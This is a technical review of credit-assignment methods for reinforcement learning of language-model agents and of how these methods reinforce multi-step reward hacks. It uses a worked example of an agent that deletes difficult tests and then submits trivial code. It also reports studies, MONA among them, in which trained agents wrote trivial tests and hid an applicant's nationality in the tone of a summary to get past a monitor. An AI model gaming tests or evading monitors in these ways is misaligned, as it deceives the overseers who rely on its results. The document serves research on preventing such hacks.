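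### Results against PPO

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained RhoMath, with 1.1 billion parameters, and DeepSeekMath, with 7 billion, on GSM8K and on MATH, a dataset of competition problems. Every method could use 64 episodes per question, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO, RLOO and two methods that do not use reinforcement learning. Its lead was larger on MATH, the harder dataset. It also had higher test accuracy than the others at the same training accuracy.

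| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per training step, PPO | 80 s | 312 s |
| Average time per training step, VinePPO | 380 s | 583 s |
| Reduction in steps to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in time to match PPO's best accuracy | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

The average step times suggest a saving closer to a factor of 1.9 for the smaller model, so the factor of 3.0 may be too high. VinePPO also saves the memory a value network needs, about 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model.

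Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the smaller model's accuracy rose as $K$ increased from 1 to 3 to 9. Runs with more continuations also improved faster in wall-clock time, although each iteration took longer. This is consistent with the table for the coding example, where most of the gain comes before $K = 9$.

The PPO runs compared with VinePPO used $\lambda = 1$, the best value in a search from 0.95 to 1, so the critic served only as a baseline. VinePPO's advantage over PPO is therefore mainly evidence that less noisy credit helps. It provides little evidence about what happens when a critic's bias keeps credit from reaching an early step.

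### An audit of the critic

To test the value estimates, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations from each step of DeepSeekMath's responses and treated the average as the true value. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of this average. PPO's critic started with low accuracy and improved to 65%, while VinePPO's estimates were correct 70 to 90% of the time throughout training.

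Much of VinePPO's score must come from states where the outcome is almost settled. The average of nine binary rewards is always a multiple of 1/9, and none of these multiples is within 0.05 of 0.5. In the coding example, the estimate would count as correct 25% of the time after the setup and 30% of the time before it. The true values in the audit also have a standard error of up to 0.03.

A second test is closer to what credit assignment requires. It sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether the step with the highest predicted value also had the highest measured value. The critic stayed near the 20% expected from guessing for most of training and improved only slightly, while VinePPO's estimates identified the best step with high accuracy. Yet the critic's predictions explained 70 to 90% of the variance in the true values, so it was well trained by the usual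 standard. A critic could reach that figure by recognising which problems are hard, even if it could not tell good steps from bad ones within a solution.

The critic's average error also grew towards the end of a response, while the error of the sampled estimates shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the critic to rely on memorisation. The longer context later in a response makes the policy more predictable, so its continuations agree more often.

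The critic is most accurate at early steps, where sampling is least accurate, but it can have a small average error and still miss a rare early setup entirely. A critic that predicted 0.24 whatever the agent did would be wrong by 0.36 in the 10% of episodes with weakened tests and by 0.04 in the rest, an average of 0.07. Nine-sample estimates would have an average error of 0.11. The critic would therefore have the lower error in the audit despite ignoring the setup, while the noisier estimates would credit the setup correctly on average. A fairer test for early steps would be how well each method chooses among five next steps, reported by position.

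### Restoring the files as well as the text

An agent that deletes tests changes the disk as well as the transcript. Suppose a developer feeds the transcript back to the model but runs the continuations on a fresh copy of the repository, where the tests are intact. The agent still acts as if the tests were weak. Half the time it submits trivial code, which now fails, and otherwise it succeeds with probability 0.2. The measured value after the setup is then 0.1, and the setup's estimated advantage is −0.14 instead of +0.36. Training would discourage the setup, but only because the measurement is wrong. Missing files or stopped processes could distort the credit given to honest steps in the same way.

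The number of continuations is also an obstacle. Zhang reports an average of 64 turns per episode for one setup on software repairs. At nine continuations per turn, that makes 576 per episode. If each runs for half an episode on average, they produce as much text as 288 additional episodes. Later methods for agents therefore either sample no extra continuations or sample them at only a few points.

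### GiGPO and repeated states

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, avoid restoration by waiting for episodes to reach the same state on their own. Agents often return to the same web page or the same room, and episodes of one group all start in the same place. Their method, GiGPO, collects every visit to a state within the group and compares the actions taken there. In the notation of *State2State* (2026), which uses GiGPO as one of its training methods, an action's advantage is

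$$A(a_t) = A^E(\tau) + \omega A^S(a_t).$$

$A^E(\tau)$ is the usual group-relative advantage of the whole episode. $A^S(a_t)$ is the discounted reward that followed the action minus the average discounted reward over all visits to that state. This difference can also be divided by the standard deviation over those visits. The weight $\omega$ sets how much $A^S(a_t)$ counts.

Feng and colleagues report gains over GRPO of more than 12% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and more than 9% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The extra computation took less than 0.002% of training time.

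GiGPO would do little to improve the credit given to an early setup step in the coding example. All eight episodes begin with the same repository, so the average over visits to that state is the group's mean reward. Without a discount, $A^S$ then repeats $A^E$, and a setup followed by failure gets negative credit twice. The method improves the baseline at later states, but still bases each action's credit on the one reward that followed it. It would give more precise credit to the exploit if several episodes reached the same weakened repository, because it would compare trivial code with honest attempts made there instead of with the whole group.

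Discounting favours quick hacks in this comparison. With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, a success counts for 0.77 if it comes five turns after an action and 0.36 if it comes twenty turns after. If weakening the tests shortens the task, that setup step gets credit for speed as well as for success.

Recognising a repeated state is harder in a code repository than in a game. *TAPO* (2026) describes GiGPO as grouping steps that share the same environment observation, while *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) matches states by an identifier that the developer has to define. If the identifier covers only the latest terminal message, a repository with weakened tests can match an intact one. If it covers every file, two agents' states will seldom match after their first edits. A state visited only once has nothing to be compared with, so its $A^S$ is zero.

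### PROVER and the choice of one segment

Two methods from September and October 2026 keep VinePPO's fresh continuations but sample fewer of them. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the September method, PROVER. In each group of eight episodes with one, two or three successes, a second language model, the judge, compares the shortest successful episode with the failures and selects up to four consecutive turns that may explain the difference. PROVER then restores the transcript and the environment to their states before and after those turns and samples eight continuations from each point. If the average reward is higher after the turns than before them, PROVER adds the increase to the turns' GRPO advantage.

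Jung and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA, which requires looking up answers. They compared PROVER with several alternatives, including GRPO with enough extra episodes to match PROVER's sampling, and SPO-chain, which measures values at fixed boundaries much as VinePPO does. The scores are averages over the three tasks.

| Method | 2-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
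|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.07 | 60.12 |
| GRPO with extra episodes | 53.60 | 59.79 |
| GiGPO | 55.53 | 59.90 |
| SPO-chain | 50.45 | 60.55 |
| PROVER | 59.43 | 64.40 |

The second row shows that the same amount of extra sampling did not help when it went into larger groups, which partly answers the objection about compute. Measurement alone also wasn't enough. When Jung and colleagues selected the turns at random, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.7, slightly below plain GRPO. On SearchQA, only 19.5% of the random segments showed an increase in reward, compared with 62.5% of those that PROVER's usual judge selected. SPO-chain's weak result should be read with some caution, because the researchers simplified the method to three equal segments per successful episode to limit compute. The scores average repeated evaluations, so they do not show how much separate training runs would differ.

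PROVER generated only 2.4 to 16.8% more text than GRPO, but clock time sometimes rose by more. A training step on SearchQA, for example, took 2.25 minutes instead of 1.39. Restoring state may take longer than generating text. On ALFWorld, a related method that branches each episode like a tree generated a third less text than GRPO but took 7.18 minutes per step instead of 3.39. Jung and colleagues attribute the extra time to sequential branching and state restoration.

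PROVER's rules for choosing what to measure suit a newly discovered hack unusually well. On the version of the coding task where honest attempts never pass, every success is a hack, and almost every group with any successes has between one and three, so the group qualifies for measurement. On easier prompts, the preference for the shortest success would favour a hack that is quicker than honest work. The judge is not allowed to select the last turn, so it cannot choose an exploit that consists of the final submission, but it can choose the earlier moves.

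If the judge selects the setup, the sampled continuations give a value of 0.05 before it and 0.5 after it. In a group with one success, the setup's tokens then get $0.875 + 0.45 = 1.33$ on average, while the rest of the episode gets 0.875. The judge's instructions limit it to actions "whose own behavior should be reinforced", but do not mention success through cheating. A judge that classified the deletion as cheating might not select it, and the setup would then get only the shared advantage. Any protection against the extra credit would come from the judge, because the measurement would only show that the setup makes success more likely.

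Discarding negative estimates also introduces a bias, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. If the judge selected an irrelevant file name at the start of the original example, sampling error alone would raise its average credit from zero to about 0.08. PROVER would still give the setup more credit, about 0.37.

### ProbePO and a fixed budget of continuations

*ProbePO* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's uncertainty to choose where to measure, without a judge. For each group of eight responses, it has a budget of 40 continuations, enough to measure five points with eight samples each. It ranks the boundaries between steps by the maximum entropy over the next eight tokens. Entropy is higher when the policy spreads its probability over many possible tokens.

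Eight samples are noisy, so ProbePO pulls each average towards the group's mean reward $\mu$:

$$\hat V = \frac{8\,\hat V_{\text{raw}} + 4\mu}{12}.$$

The rises and falls between points then shift credit among segments of the response, while the average credit per token stays at the GRPO value.

Hu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and averaged each model's accuracy over six benchmarks. ProbePO scored higher than GRPO on all three, by 1.72, 1.88 and 2.85 points. With DeepSeekMath 7B, ProbePO scored 19.34 and took 231 hours of computing on H200 processors, while VinePPO scored 17.31 and took 944 hours. ProbePO sampled at most 2,560 continuations per update, and VinePPO sampled 27,265 on average.

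VinePPO did not beat GRPO's average of 17.62 in this setting. It did score higher than GRPO on MATH-500, the test set closest to the training data (43.69 to 42.55). The original VinePPO paper reported 46.0 on that test, but Hu and colleagues used a stricter grader. Their comparison suggests that VinePPO's gains are smaller on problems unlike those used in training.

Entropy is a weak guide to which steps matter. In a check on stored responses, its rank correlation with how much the next token affected the expected reward was only about 0.27. In a separate experiment, choosing the sampling points at random instead lowered the average score by 1.30 points, so entropy still helped, but it could easily miss the step that sets up a reward hack. If a model has a 10% chance of weakening the tests and a 90% chance of leaving them alone, that choice has an entropy of 0.33 nats. A choice among ten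 equally likely file names has an entropy of 2.30 nats, so it would get the sampling budget first.

To isolate the setup, ProbePO also has to measure a point between it and the exploit. Suppose it does so a tenth of the way through the episode, and the continuations there average exactly 0.6. The pull towards the group mean of 0.24 reduces this to 0.48. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the segment with the setup then gets

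$$0.1\,(R - 0.24) + 1.8\,(0.48 - 0.24),$$

which is +0.51 if the episode succeeds and +0.41 if it fails. A shared advantage would give +0.76 and −0.24. ProbePO would thus reinforce the setup even when the agent never exploited it. Everything else in that first tenth would get the same credit, including any filler, and a rare setup would benefit only if the budget reached it. Hu and colleagues tested the method only on single responses to mathematics problems, where there is no environment to restore.

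### Reweighting tokens without continuations

Some methods sample no continuations and instead redistribute credit from the text of one episode. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* proposes OAR, which masks each token in turn and measures how much the model's distribution over final answers changes. Tokens with a large effect get a larger share of the GRPO advantage, and the others get a smaller one. Masking requires an additional pass through the model for each token, so the paper also offers an approximation that uses a single backward pass. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.3 under GRPO to 53.7 with masking and 53.2 with the approximation.

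OAR could credit a setup strongly. If the agent submits trivial code because it has just deleted the difficult tests, masking the deletion command should make that code less likely. Suppose the command gets a weight of 2 when the exploit follows and 0.5 when it doesn't. Its average credit in the coding example is then

$$0.5 \times 2 \times 0.76 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.76 - 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.24 = 0.75,$$

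about twice its true advantage. The weights are invented, but they show that a factor which depends on later text can bias the average. The effect could also vanish, because OAR masks one token at a time. If the terminal replies that the tests are gone, the model can still read this after the command itself is masked, and the command's weight may be small.

OAR also measures effects on the answer rather than the reward. It doesn't rerun the tests, so it would give little weight to a deletion that made honest code pass without changing that code. A sampled continuation in the restored repository would detect the deletion's effect. OAR's weights are never negative, so a setup in a failed episode still loses probability, possibly more than the tokens around it.

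GRPO-λ doesn't sample continuations either. It brings PPO's λ to GRPO, so a token's weight depends on its distance from the reward rather than on any measured effect. An early setup step can therefore lose its credit however useful it was, as it does under PPO when the critic's value estimates don't reflect the step's usefulness.

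## The case that the reach of the reward matters more than the estimator

REINFORCE, VinePPO and PPO with an accurate critic give the coding agent's setup different credit in a single episode, but on average they all give it +0.36, because each estimates how the setup changes the reward at the end of the episode. On this view, training strengthens a setup whenever later rewards count towards earlier actions, whichever estimator is used. A developer who wants to prevent multi-step hacks would then have to stop later rewards from counting towards earlier actions, and switching between GRPO, PPO and VinePPO does not do that.

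The main evidence comes from Farquhar and colleagues' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It keeps the usual training algorithm but applies each reward only to the step where it arrives, so earlier steps get no credit for it.

### An objective that stops at the current step

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step $i$ to maximise the expected sum $r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T$. MONA maximises only

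$$r_i^I + r_i^A,$$

where $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is approval, an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or another model, but must judge the action without observing its actual consequences. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, though only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

In the coding example, deleting the difficult tests earns no immediate reward. If the overseer is indifferent to the deletion, it gets zero credit, however much reward the exploit later earns. The final submission still earns its reward in its own step, so the agent can learn to submit trivial code whenever the tests happen to be weak. The hack could then rise from 5% of episodes to 10%, but no further unless shared parameters made the setup more common by accident. Honest early work also gets no credit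 from the final reward and depends on the overseer's approval.

Farquhar and colleagues state the argument as a theorem about causal influence diagrams, which draw an arrow from each action or state to whatever it directly affects. The theorem uses a criterion from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity exactly when a path of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that the action is meant to maximise. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such a path exists for every later step $j$:

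$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

The agent therefore has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, only the rewards $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$ count for $a_i$, so the agent has an incentive to control only these two rewards and the state $s_i$ that leads to them.

The diagram describes the objective and not the estimator, so the theorem applies equally to GRPO and PPO but gives no information about how training proceeds. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues add that MONA cannot guarantee the absence of multi-step hacks, because the setup step of a hack might earn approval or immediate reward for some unrelated reason, and the exploit would then be available to the agent. A longer horizon can even lower the total reward. In a small decision problem they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead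 earns 91, and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

### Writing tests and judging loans

Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, with two-step episodes. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards.

In the first task, the model reads a Python problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code. A fixed copy of Gemini rates each test for validity and correctness, but not how much of the problem the tests cover. The code's score is the fraction of these tests it passes, minus 0.002 per character. The test score counts a tenth as much as the code score. Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems, with ten random seeds per method. They told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it solved such problems too well for training to improve it.

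Under ordinary training, the agent's tests were already becoming narrower after 300 to 400 steps, while its code was still improving. By about 500 steps it was repeating one trivial test ten times. When a problem asked for a list to be sorted, it tested only a list already in order and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. Later its code just returned a constant. Its training reward was high, but its code did badly on held-out tests. The MONA agents earned less training reward and wrote better code. Both kinds of agent tried multi-step hacks during training, so MONA's success can't be explained by its agents never finding one.

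Ten copies of a correct trivial test can get full marks from the rater, so neither method penalizes this setup in the first step. MONA gave the agent no reason either to adopt trivial tests or to avoid them. Its tests probably stayed varied because the model wrote varied tests from the start. If trivial tests had scored higher, for instance because the model made fewer mistakes in them, the MONA agent could have drifted towards them as well.

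In the second task, the model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary, and the decision earns +1 if it matches the label and −1 otherwise. The labels agree with the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and with nationality in all of them, so an agent that decides by cash flow can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

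Over five seeds, ordinary training exceeded this limit and MONA roughly reached it. The monitor imposed almost no penalties on either agent. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant, whose label is always "reject", than for a Welsh one.

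In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded references to nationality. The agent still hid the nationality in the tone. The researchers suggest that the model was already unlikely to mention nationality before training, and that this shaped what it explored.

Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether the loan hack needed both steps. They gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and measured how much less reward it earned than the trained agent. Early in ordinary training the difference was small, so the summaries worked by swaying even an untrained model. Later the difference grew to about half of the agent's reward, which suggests the agent had learned to use its own hints. But the measure is not specific to hidden hints, because the MONA agent showed a similar difference after learning only to make better decisions. In the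 coding example, the corresponding quantity is the probability of the exploit after the setup, which is above zero from the start.

### Blocking a camera

In the third experiment, the hack requires a setup step that earns nothing by itself. An agent in a small grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. Each box that falls in earns 1, each move subtracts 0.01, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box fall in. An agent that first pushes a box in front of the camera can then push both boxes into the hole and collect 2, minus the penalty for its moves.

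Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's policy by value iteration, which works out values from the rules of the game without sampling any episodes. It starts with a value of zero everywhere and repeatedly applies

$$V_t(s) \leftarrow \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r_t(s,a) + V_{t+1}(s')\big].$$

Stopping after $M$ updates makes the agent take account of only the next $M$ steps. With $M = 1$ and accurate approval, which is MONA, the agent did not learn to block the camera. As $M$ increased, blocking became more common. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the hack appeared only at larger values of $M$.

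This is the cleanest support for the view, because only the reach of the reward changed and the calculation has no critic, sampled rewards or noise. But value iteration evaluates every possible action, including ones a language model would almost never sample, so it cannot show how long a method that samples actions would take to find the hack.

The researchers repeated the comparison with PPO and a small neural network, averaging ten runs per method. Ordinary PPO learned to block the camera, and the MONA version learned to push in a single box. When they started from a policy that always hacked, the MONA version unlearned the hack in about as many training steps as it needed to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. Shortening the reach of the reward therefore both prevented the hack and removed it once the agent had learned it.

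### The estimator behind "ordinary RL"

The MONA experiments demonstrate the problem of an early step getting credit for a late reward, but none of them used GRPO, RLOO or plain REINFORCE, so they are not evidence about critic-free training. In the appendices, Farquhar and colleagues describe using a policy-gradient algorithm with proprietary details for the test-writing task. They trained a "value estimator LLM" alongside the policy, at ten times the policy's learning rate. They used the same training scheme for the loan task, so the language model experiments had a critic. The camera experiments used either value iteration or PPO.

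The results show that a critic does not prevent multi-step hacks, but whether the critic helped produce them depends on $\lambda$, which the paper does not give. If $\lambda$ was small and the critic's value estimates did not reflect the trivial tests, little of the code's reward would have reached the tests, because the second response could be up to 4,096 tokens long. The agent learned to write trivial tests anyway, so either the critic's estimates did reflect them or the reward reached them in another way.

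Within each experiment, though, the comparison isolates the reach of the reward. To implement MONA, the researchers split every episode into single steps, added approval where the reward did not already include it, and ran the same policy-gradient update. The hack disappeared with the estimator unchanged. The paper does not include the opposite experiment, which would keep the reach and change the estimator.

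### Approval computed from outcomes

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a further loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model read each summary and make the decision, and they used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval. Training still optimised only one step at a time, and no reward from the agent's own later step reached the summary. The hack returned anyway. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the tone influenced the frozen model's decisions and therefore the approval.

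They prove a related result that explains why. Suppose the approval for an action is the value, under some policy $\pi$, of the state that follows. The one-step objective is then, on average,

$$r_i + V_\pi(s_{i+1}) = Q_\pi(s_i, a_i),$$

and choosing the best action by this measure does at least as well as $\pi$ over the whole episode. They present this as a way to improve on a human expert. If $\pi$ is instead the agent's own current policy, maximising the objective is policy improvement, the basic operation of ordinary reinforcement learning.

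VinePPO's sampled continuations estimate exactly this $V_\pi$, so its one-step advantages look local but consist of rewards from the end of the episode. The same applies to a critic with $\lambda = 0$. Putting a discount factor $\gamma$ into the temporal-difference error shows what would make training short-sighted:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the setup step still gets +0.36 of credit from an accurate critic. With $\gamma = 0$, the critic predicts only the immediate reward, and the setup step gets zero credit. Unlike $\lambda$, $\gamma$ changes which rewards the agent is trained to earn, so setting $\lambda$ to 0 would not make the agent short-sighted.

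The table shows the setup's average credit in the coding example, first at the original exploit rate and then after the agent has learned to exploit weak tests every time. The setup's probability stays at 0.1 throughout.

| Source of the credit | Agent exploits half the time | Agent always exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward, through REINFORCE, an accurate critic or VinePPO | +0.36 | +0.72 |
| Approval from continuations by a frozen copy of the starting agent | +0.36 | +0.36 |
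| Approval from an overseer who is indifferent to weaker tests | 0 | 0 |

The frozen copy stops the credit from growing as the agent improves at the exploit, but it cannot remove the credit, because the copy already exploits weak tests half the time.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer judges whether the action would help them finish the task personally. In a less restrictive version, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right choice in many cases, the overseer judges how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. Near the unsafe end, the agent finishes the episode in a simulator. At the very end, the overseer plays it out in the real environment, which is ordinary reinforcement learning, and VinePPO belongs at this end of the ranking.

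### Agents trained over many steps

The language model tasks in *MONA* have only two steps. Two studies from 2026 trained agents in longer episodes with faulty rewards, so they are a natural place to look for learned setups.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in groups of four episodes of up to 50 moves each. Two of the four training environments have an observed reward, which the agent optimises, and a hidden reward that measures the intended behaviour. Before training, all the models scored near the bottom on both.

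In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The trained agents learned to take the shortcut. With the 7-billion-parameter model, two of three seeds reached about +25 on the observed reward and +10 on the hidden reward. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about +40 observed and +25 hidden before its training had fully converged. The gap was around 15 points at both sizes. The agent does not have to set up this hack, because it does not cause the supervisor's absence.

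In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track but earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The agents learned to keep stepping on and off one tile. Stepping off earns nothing but makes the next reward possible, so this behavior might count as a multi-step hack under a strict reading of the definition. But the reward follows within a move, and the agent's position is the only thing it changes that a later step depends on. An estimator with almost any reach could therefore credit the step off the tile.

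The loop did not clearly earn more reward than honest behaviour. Its observed reward was about +22, while a much larger Qwen model that completed laps without any training on the task earned 24. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the smaller agents never sampled a full lap, so training had nothing better to reinforce. Replacing GRPO with GiGPO did not change the outcome in the two environments where they tried it. This fits their explanation, because even a more precise estimator cannot credit behaviour that never occurs.

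One of the gridworlds, Tomato Watering, does include tampering, since an agent can use a bucket to make every plant appear watered. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, earned 13.3 on the observed reward there and 3.4 on the hidden one, but it was tested as released. The researchers did not train any agent in that environment, so the study shows no case in which GRPO reinforced an early preparatory step.

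Experiments with coding agents are closer to the worked example. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on programming tasks whose rewards it could exploit. The agent could make up to 32 tool calls per episode. In some tasks, it had to write a replacement for a library class while the forbidden original was still installed. Others were problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, scored on test cases that the agent could see and, in half of these problems, edit. Training lasted 50 steps, with 40 tasks per step and eight episodes per task.

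ImpossibleBench measures hacking with tests that contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The hack rate rose from 3% to 38% on the version built from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but only slightly on the version built from SWE-bench. Models that had first been trained to follow written principles, including a rule against gaming evaluations, still learned to hack.

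An agent that edited the olympiad test cases and then submitted code to match would have carried out a setup and an exploit. But it could also pass without first changing the tests, by writing the expected outputs into its code or, in the library tasks, by calling the forbidden original. The hack rate on ImpossibleBench counts every way of passing, so the rise to 38% does not show that training reinforced a setup. The study compares differently trained starting models, not estimators. Khursheed and colleagues used GRPO in other stages of the project, and eight episodes per task would suit GRPO here too.

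Their control runs illustrate another way to shorten the reward's reach. They trained two models on bug-fixing tasks and restored the original tests before scoring, so that no edit to the tests could affect the reward. If the coding agent's developers did the same, trivial code would always fail. The expected reward after the setup would be $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, compared with 0.2 without it, and the setup's advantage would be −0.09. GRPO, PPO with an accurate critic and VinePPO would all discourage the setup on average. Unlike MONA, restoring the tests lets honest early steps keep their full credit from the final reward, but it works only against a form of tampering that the developers have anticipated.

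### Reach as a condition, speed as a separate matter

Setups are not always learned, even when later reward reaches them. Farquhar and colleagues report a failed experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Under ordinary training, rewards from later auctions counted towards earlier bids, and the agents could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. They sometimes tried such schemes, even encoding their price limits in the size of an opening bid, and their rewards rose when they did. But they always returned to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to several agents changing at once and to much longer episodes.

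Reach is better understood as a necessary condition. If no later reward counts towards the setup and the overseer does not approve of the setup, no estimator will systematically reinforce it. If later reward counts, the agent can learn the setup, but only if it samples the setup and the update stands out from the noise. Both depend on the algorithm and the amount of training. In the coding example, REINFORCE needs about three times as many episodes as an algorithm that knows the true advantages. A short training run could therefore produce frequent hacking under one estimator and hardly any under another, even with the same faulty reward and reach.

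The estimator can also affect how far the reward reaches in practice. If the critic hasn't yet learned that weak tests lead to reward, a small $\lambda$ can make training behave as if it were short-sighted, even when the objective includes the final reward. That limit lasts only until the critic learns the connection, whereas MONA's limit is part of the objective and stays in place however well the critic predicts.

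## Which scheme reinforces the setup first when the exploit is rare

The coding agent has so far exploited weak tests half the time, but an agent at the start of training would probably do so less often. Suppose it still deletes the difficult tests in 10% of episodes, perhaps because they look redundant, but then submits trivial code in only 1% of those episodes. It then completes the whole hack in one episode out of a thousand. With so few successful hacks to learn from, an estimator's noise or bias could determine whether training reinforces the setup at all.

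The figures that follow are derivations, not measurements. They assume that:

- the setup and the exploit each have an adjustable number of their own;
- honest attempts always succeed 20% of the time;
- 1,000 tokens separate the two moves;
- the baseline equals the true expected reward;
- no penalty holds the model near its starting point.

Real training violates all of these to some degree, and the first one most, because a language model's choices share parameters.

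### A setup worth less than one point in a hundred

The value after the setup falls from 0.6 to

$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.2 = 0.208.$$

Without the setup it is still 0.2, so the value at the start is 0.2008 and the setup's advantage is 0.0072. The expected change in its log-odds per episode is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.008 = 0.00072$, one fiftieth of the earlier 0.036. Nearly all of this comes from the one episode in a thousand that contains the full hack. The other episodes' contributions cancel on average but still add noise.

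The table compares what the setup receives under four schemes. VinePPO uses nine continuations per boundary. The last two columns give the number of episodes needed for the standard error to match the setup's average update, first for this task and then for a version where honest attempts never pass.

| Scheme | Credit in a full hack | Credit after a setup without the exploit | Average credit | Standard deviation | Episodes needed | Episodes needed, no honest solution |
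|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared advantage (REINFORCE) | +0.80 | +0.80 or −0.20 | +0.007 | 0.41 | 28,500 | 1,000 |
| PPO, blind critic, λ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never, in practice | never, in practice |
| PPO, accurate critic, λ = 0.95 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.007 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| VinePPO | +0.007 on average | +0.007 on average | +0.007 | 0.19 | 6,300 | 130 |

Three of the schemes give the setup the same average update, as the equal-expectation proof requires, but they differ greatly in noise. REINFORCE needed 23 episodes when the agent exploited weak tests half the time. With the exploit this rare, it needs more than a thousand times as many, because the required number grows roughly with the inverse square of the exploit's probability. Khursheed and colleagues trained on 16,000 episodes in all. If every task allowed the hack and the policy didn't change, a run of that size would contain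 about 16 full hacks, and the setup's average update would still be smaller than its standard error.

VinePPO's measurements also provide little information about an event this rare. Nine continuations from the weakened tests include an exploit only 8.6% of the time. In the other cases, VinePPO compares honest work with honest work, and the estimated advantage is negative in 37% of episodes and positive in 40%. VinePPO needs fewer episodes than REINFORCE, but each requires 18 continuations for the setup alone, so the total is about 119,000 agent runs.

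The exploit is much easier to learn than the setup. Its log-odds rise by 0.00079 per episode on average, about as much as the setup's, but under REINFORCE that rise can be distinguished from noise after only about 1,000 episodes. This is because trivial code on weak tests always passes, while most setups lead to honest attempts that pass or fail for unrelated reasons.

### Where the accurate critic gets its accuracy

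PPO needs only seven episodes if its critic already predicts an average reward of 0.208 after the deletion and 0.2 without it. A critic that learns from final rewards needs about 28,500 episodes before the difference between those two averages is as large as its standard error. REINFORCE needs the same number, since both must estimate the same small difference from the same rewards.

A critic can do better if it already has accurate values for later states and trains on its own later predictions instead of the final reward. Chance successes and failures in honest attempts then no longer affect its training targets, and about 1,000 episodes are enough, roughly the number it takes for one full hack to occur. The critic could also have learned about weakened tests from other tasks. But any prediction error larger than 0.008 can hide or reverse the signal, and the audit published with VinePPO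 counted predictions as correct if they were within 0.05.

Published critics are far less precise than this. With the TPPO critic of Wang and colleagues, the signs of the advantages agreed with a reference from sampled continuations 15 to 20 percentage points more often than with PPO's critic at the last four checks. Those advantages used λ = 1, though, where the critic is only a baseline. For an exploit at 1%, the blind row of the table therefore describes token-level PPO with λ = 0.95 more realistically, and shared advantages would reinforce the setup first. If the exploit is common enough to change the value by several tenths, a critic could plausibly detect the change, and the order may reverse.

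### How often a group contains the full hack

A group of eight episodes contains at least one full hack with probability $1 - 0.999^8$, or 0.8%. For a group of 64 it is 6%. Most groups still update the policy, because honest attempts succeed in some episodes and fail in others. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive the probability that a group of $N$ produces an update while missing a rare kind of rewarded episode:

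$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall chance of reward and $\tau$ is the chance of the rare kind of reward. If the rare kind is the full hack, $\tau$ is 0.001 and $\mu$ is 0.2008. The formula then gives 32% for groups of two, 83% for groups of eight and 94% for groups of 64. The percentage falls only when groups are large enough to include the hack regularly.

Updates that miss the hack can still affect it. In a simplified model that treats each complete response as one action, Plyusov and colleagues show that rewarded responses outside the sample can lose probability even while the total chance of reward increases. Honest attempts also improve during these updates. If their success rate rose from 20% to 60%, the hack's average reward would exceed theirs by only 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the setup's average update would halve.

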